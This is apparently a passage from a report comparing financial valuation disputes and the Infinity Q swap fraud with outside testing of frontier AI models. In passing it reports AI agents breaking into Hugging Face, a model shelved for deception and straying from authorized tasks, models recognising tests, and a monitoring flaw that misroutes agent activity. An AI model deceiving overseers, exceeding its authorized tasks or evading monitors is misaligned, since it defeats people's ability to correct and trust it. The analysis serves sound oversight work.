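| November 23, 2007 | AIG posts $1.55 billion more, for a total of $2.0 billion |
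| June 26, 2008 | The two agree to use third-party prices to close part of the gap, and AIG is to post about $485 million more |
| September 15, 2008 | Rating agencies downgrade AIG; Goldman's calls total $10.1 billion, of which AIG has posted $7.6 billion |
| September 16, 2008 | The Federal Reserve Bank of New York announces an $85 billion loan to AIG |

Goldman's first demand was more than 28 times AIG's own figure of $64 million, according to Ash and Friedman's *$2bn margin call with AIG Financial Products* (2010). Internal Goldman emails from July 2007 explain the demand. Goldman had just cut its marks on the underlying securities, in some cases from about 6 points below face value to between 20 and 25 points below, which no other dealer had done yet. Its traders made the cut because they thought the old marks had gone stale with so few people trading, not because the market had moved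 that day.

Goldman had an interest in low marks because they brought in cash. It had also bet against the wider mortgage market, and in September 2007 it reported that gains on those bets had more than offset its losses on subprime and similar mortgages. Goldman long maintained that collateral from AIG went straight to its clients, which would have weakened its motive. But Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Commission's final report found AIG had paid $2.9 billion for Goldman's own account, although a person familiar with the trades said that Goldman made no profit on it.

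A comparison that AIG staff circulated in November 2007 shows how far apart the marks were:

| Security | Goldman | Another dealer | AIG's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke Funding | 70 | 85 (Merrill Lynch) | 99.81 |
| Ischus CDO II | 55 | 90 (Credit Suisse) | 99.92 |
| Altius II Funding | 87.5 | 85 (Credit Suisse) | 100 |
| Sherwood Funding | 60 | 90 (Morgan Stanley) | 100 |

Goldman's mark was the lowest in three of the four cases, and in two of those the other dealer's mark was much closer to AIG's than to Goldman's. Goldman's marks may well have been too low. But every dealer's mark was well below AIG's, whose model barely reflected the collapse of the mortgage market. An AIG executive calculated that Goldman's call would come to $1.5 billion at the prices Merrill used for its own collateral calls, or $1.66 billion at the average of other dealers' prices, both far more than the $450 million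 AIG had posted. Some of the agreement between banks was not independent evidence, though, because many of Société Générale's marks came from Goldman.

AIG's own marks came from people with an incentive to keep them high. In July 2007, an executive said privately that the securities could be worth anything from 80 to 95, but that AIG shouldn't buy any at 90 because its accountants would then make it mark down the rest. According to ProPublica, the head of the unit told an accounting executive he had kept him out of the valuation for fear he would "pollute the process". In early November, days after Goldman asked for a further $2.8 billion, AIG reported a loss of $352 million on all its swaps, of which Goldman's contracts made up only about a quarter.

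Goldman's marks were informative partly because AIG had to either pay or explain line by line why it wouldn't. In late November, AIG's auditor told AIG's executives that the demands were a major data point for valuing the whole portfolio. Goldman's spending also fitted its stated view. It bought $100 million of protection against AIG's own default on the day of the first call and had $3.2 billion by the following May. Goldman could have bought this protection simply because AIG was refusing to pay, so the purchases don't prove that it believed its exact marks, but they make it harder to dismiss the whole dispute as a bluff.

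A counterparty's financial interest can also make its marks less accurate. That November, Merrill's prices for the riskier group of securities averaged 90 when it sent AIG valuations and about 81 when it asked AIG for collateral. Perhaps Merrill took more care when cash was at stake, or perhaps it wanted more cash. Goldman's later demands don't show who was right in July 2007, because the market kept falling and the downgrade in September 2008 entitled AIG's counterparties to more collateral. The safest conclusion is that AIG should have treated Goldman's first call as a reason to check its own model, even if it was right to dispute the amount.

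### Who could be the counterparty for an AI model

A counterparty in AI testing would need enough skill to form its own view of a model and something to lose if the developer's view is too optimistic.

An insurer that covers a developer has a financial reason to test the developer's model, or to pay someone who can. Suppose it covers up to $500 million of damage to other people and charges $10 million a year. If the chance of a full payout is 1% a year, the insurer expects to pay $5 million a year. If the chance is 4%, it expects to pay $20 million, twice what it charges. The insurer might exaggerate the danger to justify a higher premium, but a competitor could then undercut it.

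Because this insurer's liability is capped at $500 million, it pays the same amount for an attack that causes $50 billion of damage as for one that causes $1 billion. Its premium therefore gives some indication of how likely a large loss is but almost none of how large it might be, and dangerous-capability evaluations exist mainly because of the largest losses.

**Large customers** can also test models or hire someone to do it. The defense and technology contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, as Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026). A bank that plans to give a model access to its computers will want to know whether the model writes insecure code. But it has little reason to pay for a study of whether the model could help a stranger make a virus. It may also share the developer's interest in releasing the model quickly.

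**Rival developers** have the skill, the computing power and, in principle, an opposing interest, since they gain if a competitor has to delay a model. Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Curi reported that some people thought this unlikely because competition is so fierce.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already tried something similar on a small scale. In August 2025, they published results from tests each had run on the other's publicly released models. The tests mainly concerned behavior. OpenAI tested whether Claude models followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, made up facts or schemed. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. It also tested how well they could undermine oversight,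 which is a capability. Neither company set out to measure how much the other's models could help an attacker build a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network.

The exercise did show that rivals can find faults in each other's models and be fair about it. Anthropic reported that in its simulations, OpenAI's o3 was overall as well aligned as Anthropic's own models or better. That finding is more believable because it didn't flatter Anthropic. But the models were already on sale, so neither company could delay the other's launch. If a test could delay a launch, the tester would be more tempted to be harsh. The tester might also be tempted to be lenient, since the companies would take turns testing each other and both would benefit from easy tests.

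A hostile tester can overcome doubts about its motives by demonstrating the danger. In August 2007, Goldman insisted on basing the disputed values on firm bids and offers that someone could trade on. The AI equivalent would be a recorded test that others can repeat. If a rival claims that a model can break into a certain kind of system, the rival's motives hardly matter once a third party has repeated the test and seen the model do it.

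### Which way a developer's results may lean

Managers usually gain from high marks but sometimes prefer low ones, and AI developers likewise have reasons to want either a high or a low danger score. A low score can mean an earlier release, cheaper safeguards and fewer customers turned away. Investors and customers may take a high score as a sign that a model is the most powerful on the market. Curi reported that some existing evaluations grew out of efforts to market new models through coding and math tests.

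A developer may even want both results from nearly the same skill. The ability to find flaws in software is a selling point on a coding benchmark and a danger on a cyber evaluation. One way to affect the score without falsifying anything is to change the number of attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 20% of independent attempts. Its chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ

The chance of at least one success is 20% with one attempt (n = 1) and about 89% with ten. An attacker who can tell when a break-in has worked may be able to try many times, so the 89% figure could be the relevant one. If a developer allows ten attempts on the coding test in its advertising but only one on the cyber test in its safety report, readers should ask why. They should also ask about differences in computing time or software tools.

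A developer's incentive to find a low score is probably strongest when its model is near a capability threshold. AIG cared much more about moving JPMorgan's mark from 91 to 92 than it would have about moving it from 94 to 95, because only the first change would eliminate a demand for cash. A developer whose model is just below a threshold has the same reason to stop looking for further capabilities.

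Crossing the threshold can sometimes be good for business. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its "Critical" rating, the company could say that it had the first model of its kind. So outsiders can't correct for bias by adding a few points to every developer's danger score, just as an administrator can't correct for it by adding a few percent to every counterparty's mark.

### Who tests frontier models in late 2026

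Developers' own teams do most of the testing. They work alongside private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR specializes in measuring how well models can carry out AI research and other long tasks on their own. Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. The British institute has tested models' chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, their ability to act on their own, and the strength of their safeguards.

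The clearest account of what outsiders do comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members are developers, so its report is roughly what AIMA's guide would be if only managers had written it. It describes three jobs, which correspond to rather different services in a fund:

- **Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work. An outsider might repeat selected tests, review whether they measure the right thing, or examine the reasoning from results to conclusions. This resembles an auditor testing some marks or an expert calling the manager's figure reasonable.
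- **Robustness** means testing the model with the outsider's own methods, including attempts to break its safeguards. This is closest to an independent valuation.
- **Supplementation** means helping the developer with its own tests, for instance by lending it a biosecurity specialist. A fund manager who hires an analyst gets better information, but nobody would call the analyst's work an independent mark.

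A statement that "outside experts took part" could refer to any of these. The Forum says confirmation may be enough for a model far below a threshold, but a model near or above it might also benefit from robustness testing. It adds that a developer's own staff can sometimes do this testing if they are sufficiently independent of the usual testing team. European law similarly allows a fund manager to value its own funds through a separate team.

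None of these bodies is an administrator. METR and the British institute can publish their findings, but no one is responsible for collecting every tester's results, comparing them under rules written in advance and issuing one official figure. In September 2026, Curi described a race to decide who would become the trusted outside evaluators. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing groups were too close to the top developers. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, but people move between METR and those companies. One of the lead investigators of an incident at OpenAI is also married to a man who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

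The arrangements are changing quickly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 several developers promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the program fell short of that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than promised. These arrangements are voluntary so far, but CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to make audits mandatory.

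### The case for letting developers test their own models

Developers have advantages as testers, and a system that replaced their tests with outside ones would probably find fewer dangers. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal ones. There are good reasons for this position, even though the Forum's members would be expected to take it.

A developer knows what data it used, which tools the model learned to use and which prompts tend to get good results, all of which help with elicitation. It also owns the computers. Running a hard cyber task hundreds of times, or training a special version of the model to bring out a hidden skill, may be routine for a frontier developer and unaffordable for a small nonprofit.

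In-house testing also helps with secrecy, because every outside group that handles an unreleased model is another possible target for thieves. The Forum notes that outsiders may be unable to repeat some tests because the methods depend on trade secrets or on systems that a developer can't share securely.

A developer can also test earlier and more often than an outsider. The AI Security Institute's early estimate for its lightest tier of testing was one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report, whereas a developer can run automated tests on each new version of a model during training. It can also test versions that the public will never see, which matters because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often got only the final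 version, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests couldn't have caught the incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which hopes to do such work itself, concludes that outside testers should work inside the companies. But its argument is also a good reason for developers to have capable testers on their own staff.

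Developers sometimes act on bad results. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

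This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a release, much as a manager can mark down its own loan and give up part of a fee. But it is much weaker evidence about capability tests. Alignment tests measure how a model tends to behave, while capability tests measure what it could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. A deceptive model that wanders off its task is also a worse product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. A model that is extremely good at finding software flaws may be a better product, which would give the company a commercial reason to release it. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was fairly short. And one honest markdown doesn't show that the manager has valued the rest of the portfolio correctly.

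### The case for outside tests

The most obvious reason for outside tests is that the tester doesn't lose a product launch if the result is bad. The AI Security Institute argued that this gives outside evaluations legitimacy, including in the choice of which risks to test for. That choice matters because a developer could run every test on its list perfectly and still miss a danger if it had left out the test that would detect it.

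Outsiders also catch honest mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum says that repeating a developer's tests often reveals subtle problems, such as errors in the original setup, scoring methods with unnoticed biases, or results that change when the prompt is slightly reworded. Reviewers might also find that a capture-the-flag exercise measures puzzle-solving more than real hacking, or that a developer has treated its failure to find a danger as proof that there isn't one.

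In some areas, outsiders know more than the developer. Intelligence agencies have secret information about who is trying to make biological weapons and where those people get stuck. A government institute can use that information to design a test, while a developer working from public sources may test the wrong step.

An outside tester can be useful without being better than the developer. Suppose a developer gets its model to complete 30 out of 50 cyber tasks. An outside team with less time and computing power gets it to complete 22, including five on which the developer failed. If both sets of successes are genuine, the model can complete at least 35. Averaging the two scores would understate the model's ability, because the result, 26, is lower than even the developer's own score.

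An administrator can't favor the highest mark in the same way, since an overstated NAV hurts investors too.

If the outside team had found nothing new, that would be only mildly reassuring, particularly if it had two weeks to test the model and the developer had six months. In its first year or so of testing, the AI Security Institute itself said the science was too immature for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. A developer that cites a clean outside test as proof of safety makes the same mistake as a fund that treats a bank's rough estimate as a market price.

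## Who controls the inputs to an independent figure

Outside testers of AI models depend on developers for almost everything they need to run their tests. Independent vendors in fund valuation have a similar weakness. If a fund manager can change the inputs to a vendor's model, the vendor will produce a false price even if it has no stake in the swap it is pricing. The founder of Infinity Q Capital Management, a New York investment firm, used this weakness to overstate the value of two funds by more than $1 billion.

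### How Infinity Q's founder changed an independent service's prices

James Velissaris started Infinity Q in 2014. The firm ran a mutual fund with thousands of ordinary investors and, from 2017, a hedge fund whose investors included public pension funds and university endowments. The details of what he did are allegations from the SEC's *Complaint* (2022), but Velissaris later pleaded guilty to securities fraud in a parallel criminal case.

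Both funds held mainly cash, shares and derivatives such as swaps. Most of the swaps were variance swaps, which pay according to how much something like a share index moves. If the index moves more than an agreed amount, the bank pays the fund, and if it moves less, the fund pays the bank. Many of the swaps were "corridor" swaps, which count only the days when the index stays within a set range. They had no readily available market price, but the mutual fund still had to publish a NAV every business day.

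Infinity Q used a well-known pricing service, and the administrator took the values straight from it. Velissaris told the mutual fund's board in 2016 that Infinity Q was not involved in the valuation. In fact, he entered the terms of the swaps into the service himself, and he had four ways to change the prices that came out:

- **Altering the code.** The service had written custom models for some swaps, and customers could edit their code. A corridor swap should count a day if the index is above the lower limit and below the upper one. In one model, Velissaris changed "and" to "or", so every day counted. When SEC staff changed it back, the swap's value fell by about $5 million.
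- **Entering false terms.** He gave one swap a start date of February 18, 2020 instead of December 18. Infinity Q valued it at more than $15 million in July. With the right date, it was worth about $5 million at the end of August.
- **Choosing unsuitable models.** The SEC counted 156 corridor swaps in the mutual fund at the end of November 2020. Velissaris had used the correct model for 24 of them. For 19 others he used a model for plain variance swaps, which ignores corridors altogether.
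- **Picking favorable market data.** The service offered up to 90 sets of data on expected volatility, taken at different times of day. For two swaps on the same index with the same end date, he used 10 a.m. data for the one that gained from high volatility and 4 p.m. data for the one that gained from low volatility.

A small change to the code could have a large effect. The models multiply an index's daily variance by the number of trading days in a year, normally 252, and Velissaris sometimes raised that number to as much as 430. Because variance is the square of volatility, the payout on a hypothetical swap with an agreed volatility of 17% and an actual volatility of 20% depends on 20² − 17² = 111. With 430 days, the first term rises from 400 to about 683 and the difference to about 394, which makes the swap look three and a half times as valuable.

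Two valuation firms later recalculated the funds' values. The mutual fund's board hired one, and Infinity Q's new management hired the other.

| Date | Mutual fund NAV, reported | Recalculated | Hedge fund assets, reported | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | $156m | $150m | $16m | $15m |
| December 2019 | $770m | $678m | $740m | $636m |
| March 2020 | $1,052m | $635m | $894m | $377m |
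| September 2020 | $1,635m | $1,149m | $1,136m | $618m |

The fraud would have been hard to spot at first. The mutual fund's NAV was overstated by 1% to 6% at each quarter-end from March 2017 to September 2018, so a 5% tolerance on the whole portfolio would have caught the overstatement in only one of those seven quarters. The gap widened sharply when markets fell in March 2020, and someone who put $100 into the mutual fund at the end of that month got assets worth about $60.

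The false marks also made Infinity Q's performance look excellent. The mutual fund reported a gain of 8.95% for the first three months of 2020, while the hedge fund index it used as a benchmark lost 8.98%. Over one year, it reported a gain of 10.61%, while the index lost 4.32%. These figures attracted hundreds of millions of dollars from new investors. From 2015 to early 2021, the two funds paid Infinity Q about $74 million in management fees and more than $20 million in performance fees, though not all of this was because of the fraud. Velissaris received at least $26.9 million in profit distributions from 2019 onwards.

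The auditor's outside expert didn't catch the problem either. In September 2020, the auditor chose a swap that the mutual fund valued at more than $22 million and asked the expert to value it. Velissaris forged a new version of the contract's terms, had his staff replace the real one in the auditor's files, and told the auditor that some documents had needed updating. The expert worked from the forgery and came up with a value close to Infinity Q's. The swap settled in December for about $4 million.

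SEC staff found the altered code only after the pricing service gave them read-only access to the funds' portfolios. Infinity Q had earlier sent the staff screenshots of the screen where users enter a contract's terms, but the screenshots didn't show the code.

Velissaris pleaded guilty in November 2022 and later asked to withdraw the plea. Judge Denise Cote refused and sentenced him to 15 years in prison in April 2023 (Godoy, *Infinity Q founder sentenced to 15 years for lying about asset values*, 2023). He also agreed to forfeit about $22 million (ThinkAdvisor, *Firm Founder Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison For Fraud*, 2023). In July 2023, a judge held him responsible for paying the two funds more than $126 million (Law360, *USA v. Velissaris*). Scott Lindell, another senior officer, accepted a $100,000 penalty after the SEC (2024) alleged that he had negligently told investors and others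 that the pricing service was independent.

### Why the banks' marks were more useful

Infinity Q's counterparties valued the same swaps, often at a small fraction of Infinity Q's figure. At the end of May 2020, Infinity Q valued two swaps on an index of smaller American companies at $15.8 million and $15.7 million. A day later, the bank on the other side valued them at $71,968 and $65,726. For a third swap on the same index, Infinity Q reported a loss of $4.7 million, while the bank's mark implied a loss of $15.6 million.

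These banks had a counterparty's usual conflict of interest, and in March 2020 several of them used their low marks to demand tens of millions of dollars in cash from the funds. The pricing service had no such conflict, but the banks' marks were probably much closer to the truth. The recalculations also came out far below Infinity Q's figures, and some swaps expired worthless days after Infinity Q had given them a positive value. The SEC doesn't report what those two $15 million swaps eventually paid, so the banks' exact figures may have been too low.

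Velissaris could edit the pricing service's marks but not the banks'. That doesn't make conflicted sources generally better than independent ones. A source's incentives and the manager's control over its inputs are separate problems, and calling the service "independent" addressed only its incentives.

Infinity Q's valuation policy could have exposed the fraud, because it required a comparison with counterparties' marks at each month-end. In December 2019, the firm's chief compliance officer made this comparison for one bank, found that the marks differed "substantially", and sent the result to Velissaris, who had caused the problem. When the SEC asked for the policy in May 2020, Velissaris sent an edited version with the role of counterparties' marks removed.

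In 2018 the administrator told Infinity Q that if the manager could change a model's inputs, the price counted as the manager's own, even if the model belonged to the pricing service. This was a good rule, but the administrator assumed that the manager had not influenced prices it downloaded directly from the service, and Velissaris had already changed many of those. To apply the rule, the administrator needed to check who could edit the models rather than take Infinity Q's word for it.

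### What an outside evaluator needs from the developer

The administrator's rule would be too strict for AI. A developer controls at least one input to every test before release, because it supplies the model, so the rule would count every outside result as the developer's own. It is more useful to ask, for each input, how the result would change if the developer withheld or limited it.

Evaluators first need the right version of the model. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so a test of an earlier version will probably understate the danger. A test of a stronger internal version would overstate the danger of the public product, though that version also matters if company staff and automated agents are already using it. Evaluators also need to confirm which version they tested. The auditor's expert at Infinity Q carefully valued a contract that didn't exist,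 and evaluators could similarly test the wrong model.

Evaluators also need a version of the model without refusals, often called a "helpful-only" model. Suppose a model can complete 30 of 50 hacking tasks but refuses to attempt 20 of those 30. An evaluator with only the ordinary version will record 10 successes, while someone who steals the model or gets around its safeguards could use it to complete all 30. The ordinary version is still the right one for estimating what a typical customer can do, so evaluators should test both.

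Elicitation tools include software the model can use, further training, and access to the model's written reasoning and the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Removing any of these usually makes the model look weaker. If a model gives a dangerous correct answer once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can read the probabilities can often detect that answer directly. Written reasoning can also show whether a model failed because it couldn't do the task or because it chose not to, which matters more now that Apollo Research (2026) and others have found models recognizing when they are being tested.

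Limited computing time has two effects. Shorter runs lower the score directly, because a hard cyber task may take a model many hours. Fewer runs don't change the average success rate, but they make a score of zero much less informative. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 10 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 26%. If it fails all 100 attempts, the limit is about 3%. An evaluator who was allowed only 10 attempts can't honestly say the model is unable to do the task.

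A short deadline can make a model look either less or more capable than it is. Evaluators with only a few days will miss skills that take weeks of elicitation. They also have less time to notice that a task was broken, or that the model succeeded only because it had seen the answer. Missed dangers are probably more common, since a deadline mostly cuts short elicitation.

Internal logs record what a model did during training and inside the company. Without them, evaluators may miss behavior that their own tests don't bring out, including dangerous actions that nobody asked for. If the developer chooses which logs to share, a random sample would be useful, but a sample of transcripts that its own monitors flagged would leave out everything the monitors missed.

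Finally, evaluators can use the developer's own results to decide where to look. If the developer got the model to complete only 30 of 50 tasks, an outside team that knows which ones can spend its time on the other 20. Otherwise, it may repeat the easy ones and find less. Sharing these results too early carries some risk, because evaluators who have seen the developer's answer may stop when they reach it. To reduce that risk, they could test once before seeing any results and again afterwards.

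Nearly all of these restrictions make a model look less dangerous. Velissaris had to act to raise each price, but a developer that wants a low danger score may get one by doing nothing. It can be slow to grant access, have too few staff to answer questions, or follow its ordinary security rules. An honest developer will often do the same things for good reasons. Readers can therefore conclude that an outside result is probably too low without accusing anybody of fraud, but they need to know what the evaluator asked for and didn't get.

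### How much access outside evaluators get

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 outside evaluators could often do little more than put questions to a model and read its answers. They received limited information, much of which they couldn't verify, and had days rather than weeks for testing. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Access had improved in a few recent cases, in which evaluators saw models' written reasoning and had more time.

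The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers only ("black-box") | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
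| AL2 | Some internal data, such as answer probabilities ("grey-box") | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Full access to the model's inner workings, including the ability to train it further ("white-box") | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the test |

The last row suggests that a test meant to decide whether a developer can release a model should have the deepest access, while most outside tests at the time had something closer to the shallowest. The levels would also make reports easier to compare, much as the three levels of fair value do for investors. But they could mislead if evaluators had AL3 access for only four days, so a report should also state the time allowed.

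Deeper access can also make a model look less dangerous. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with more time and information can rule out false alarms. This gives an honest developer a selfish reason to cooperate, at least if it expects a closer evaluation to go well.

### What developers promised in September 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually in its offices, and can use its internal systems, read its documents and talk to its staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials of the idea that took place before it became a public promise. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get around some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating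 the attack on Hugging Face.

In the first trial, METR found that changing a single setting could put an agent's activity in the wrong category, where Anthropic was much less likely to monitor it. METR said this flaw was far from obvious without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The second trial showed that restrictions can weaken an investigation even when the investigators are on site. They couldn't question the model involved or directly examine some of the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

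In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outsiders "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

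Anthropic acted first, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on September 18. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In October, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

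Anthropic's terms for METR are fairly generous. Dmytro Syzov reports for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data or details of a model's design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified.

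OpenAI's November pilot gives outsiders less:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside the company for four months. They need to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list, according to NPR. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, as Apollo explained in a statement that Mowshowitz quoted.
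- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December. It can ask for more access as it goes, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **METR** is to look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
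- **Goodfire**, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, is to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four could see OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the list, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

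These results would count partly as OpenAI's own under the administrator's rule at Infinity Q, because OpenAI chooses the models, approves the Transluce staff who come in and decides on further access. But Transluce has a safeguard that Infinity Q's investors lacked. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work. OpenAI still controls the inputs, but these disclosures let readers judge how much that matters.

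Embedded evaluators also mostly assess things other than dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with similar topics: how well companies monitor their AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether models are aligned. A team could do all of this well without learning whether a model can help a beginner make a virus. Anthropic's arrangements come closer to covering dangerous capabilities, since the company also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and Accenture's work includes testing models and their safeguards. Embedded access would be very useful for capability tests, because someone inside the company can check which version of a model they have and see how the developer's own team got its results.

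Access alone won't make the results useful, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) pointed out soon after the promises. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) suggests that evaluators should try to verify or disprove specific claims by the developer, such as that training never rewarded a model for undermining its developer's control. This is better than a general review because evidence from training could disprove the claim. For dangerous capabilities, a developer might claim that a beginner with the model does no better on a virology protocol than a beginner with internet search. Evaluators would then know which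 logs, model versions and trial results to ask for.

### Security and secrecy

Giving outsiders deeper access creates security risks. A helpful-only model could help a malicious evaluator carry out a cyberattack. The probabilities a model assigns to its answers can reveal details of its design, which a competitor could use. Evaluators who work for several developers might also pass on know-how without meaning to.

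Developers can limit these risks without refusing access. Charnock and colleagues suggest software that lets evaluators run certain analyses without handling the model itself, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of everything an evaluator opens. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also examined technical safeguards for remote testing. On-site testing may be safer than remote access, because the developer doesn't have to send login details over the internet and can require evaluators to use the developer's computers.

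That solution creates a problem for the evaluators, however. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) explain in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have secrets too. An evaluator needs to keep its test questions private because a developer that saw them could train a model to fail or refuse those particular questions, which would lower the danger score without removing the danger. If the questions leaked into the training data by accident, the score might rise instead. Evaluators who run their tests on the developer's laptops should therefore get a guarantee, preferably one they can check, that the developer won't keep or study the questions.

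Developers also worry about what evaluators will publish. Apollo Research argues that a third party can examine sensitive material and report only its conclusion. This could work well for a biological threat, where the details themselves are dangerous. But readers who see only the conclusion have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer, so the evaluator should at least describe its method, the access it had and the kind of evidence it withheld.

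In their September paper, Charnock and colleagues take seriously the worry that a company could suffer for cooperating with evaluators. The evaluators might uncover an embarrassing failure, and a court could order them to hand over their records, while a competitor that never let anyone in would avoid both. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting developers check reports for errors, remove sensitive details and publish a reply. They also mention that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. This seems like a mistake, because if developers can withdraw when results are bad, the published results will be mostly good, and readers won't be able to tell how many evaluations ended early. If a contract does include such a clause, the evaluator should have the right to announce that the developer used it.

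### When evaluators grow close to their hosts

People who share an office for months tend to become friends, and evaluators may also hope the company will hire them or invite them back. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison is helpful, but a bank examiner works for the regulator and has legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. An evaluator who can lose access by annoying the company has more reason to be polite than a bank examiner does.

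A cooling-off period is a common remedy that can protect the developer or the public, depending on which jobs it covers. Charnock and colleagues mainly want to protect the developer by stopping evaluators from taking secrets to its competitors. To protect the public, the restriction needs to cover jobs at the developer itself, just as certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off rule that covered only jobs with competitors would do nothing about evaluators who hope to join OpenAI.

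Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts in its favor. Its work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps a developer fix its training is a poor choice to judge whether the training worked.

Keeping evaluators at a distance would reduce this problem but make them much less useful. It is better to have some testers inside and others who owe the developer nothing. Once a model is on sale, anyone who can use it can test it, subject to the developer's terms of use. Outside testers face refusals and usually can't see the logs, so they will often miss dangers that an embedded team would find. But if they get a public model to do something the developer and its embedded evaluators had said it couldn't,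 the inside result was wrong. They are like Infinity Q's banks, whose marks were useful because Velissaris couldn't change them.

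## Who chooses and pays the outside party

Infinity Q's founder got false prices from an honest pricing service by changing its inputs. A manager who can't do that can instead find an outside party willing to give the desired figure and reward it for doing so. Premium Point Investments, a New York firm that ran mortgage bond funds, had this kind of arrangement with a broker.

### How Premium Point got the quotes it wanted

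The details are allegations from a complaint the SEC filed in 2018. But the firm and all five people the SEC eventually sued agreed to court judgments, the last in July 2024 against a broker (SEC, 2024).

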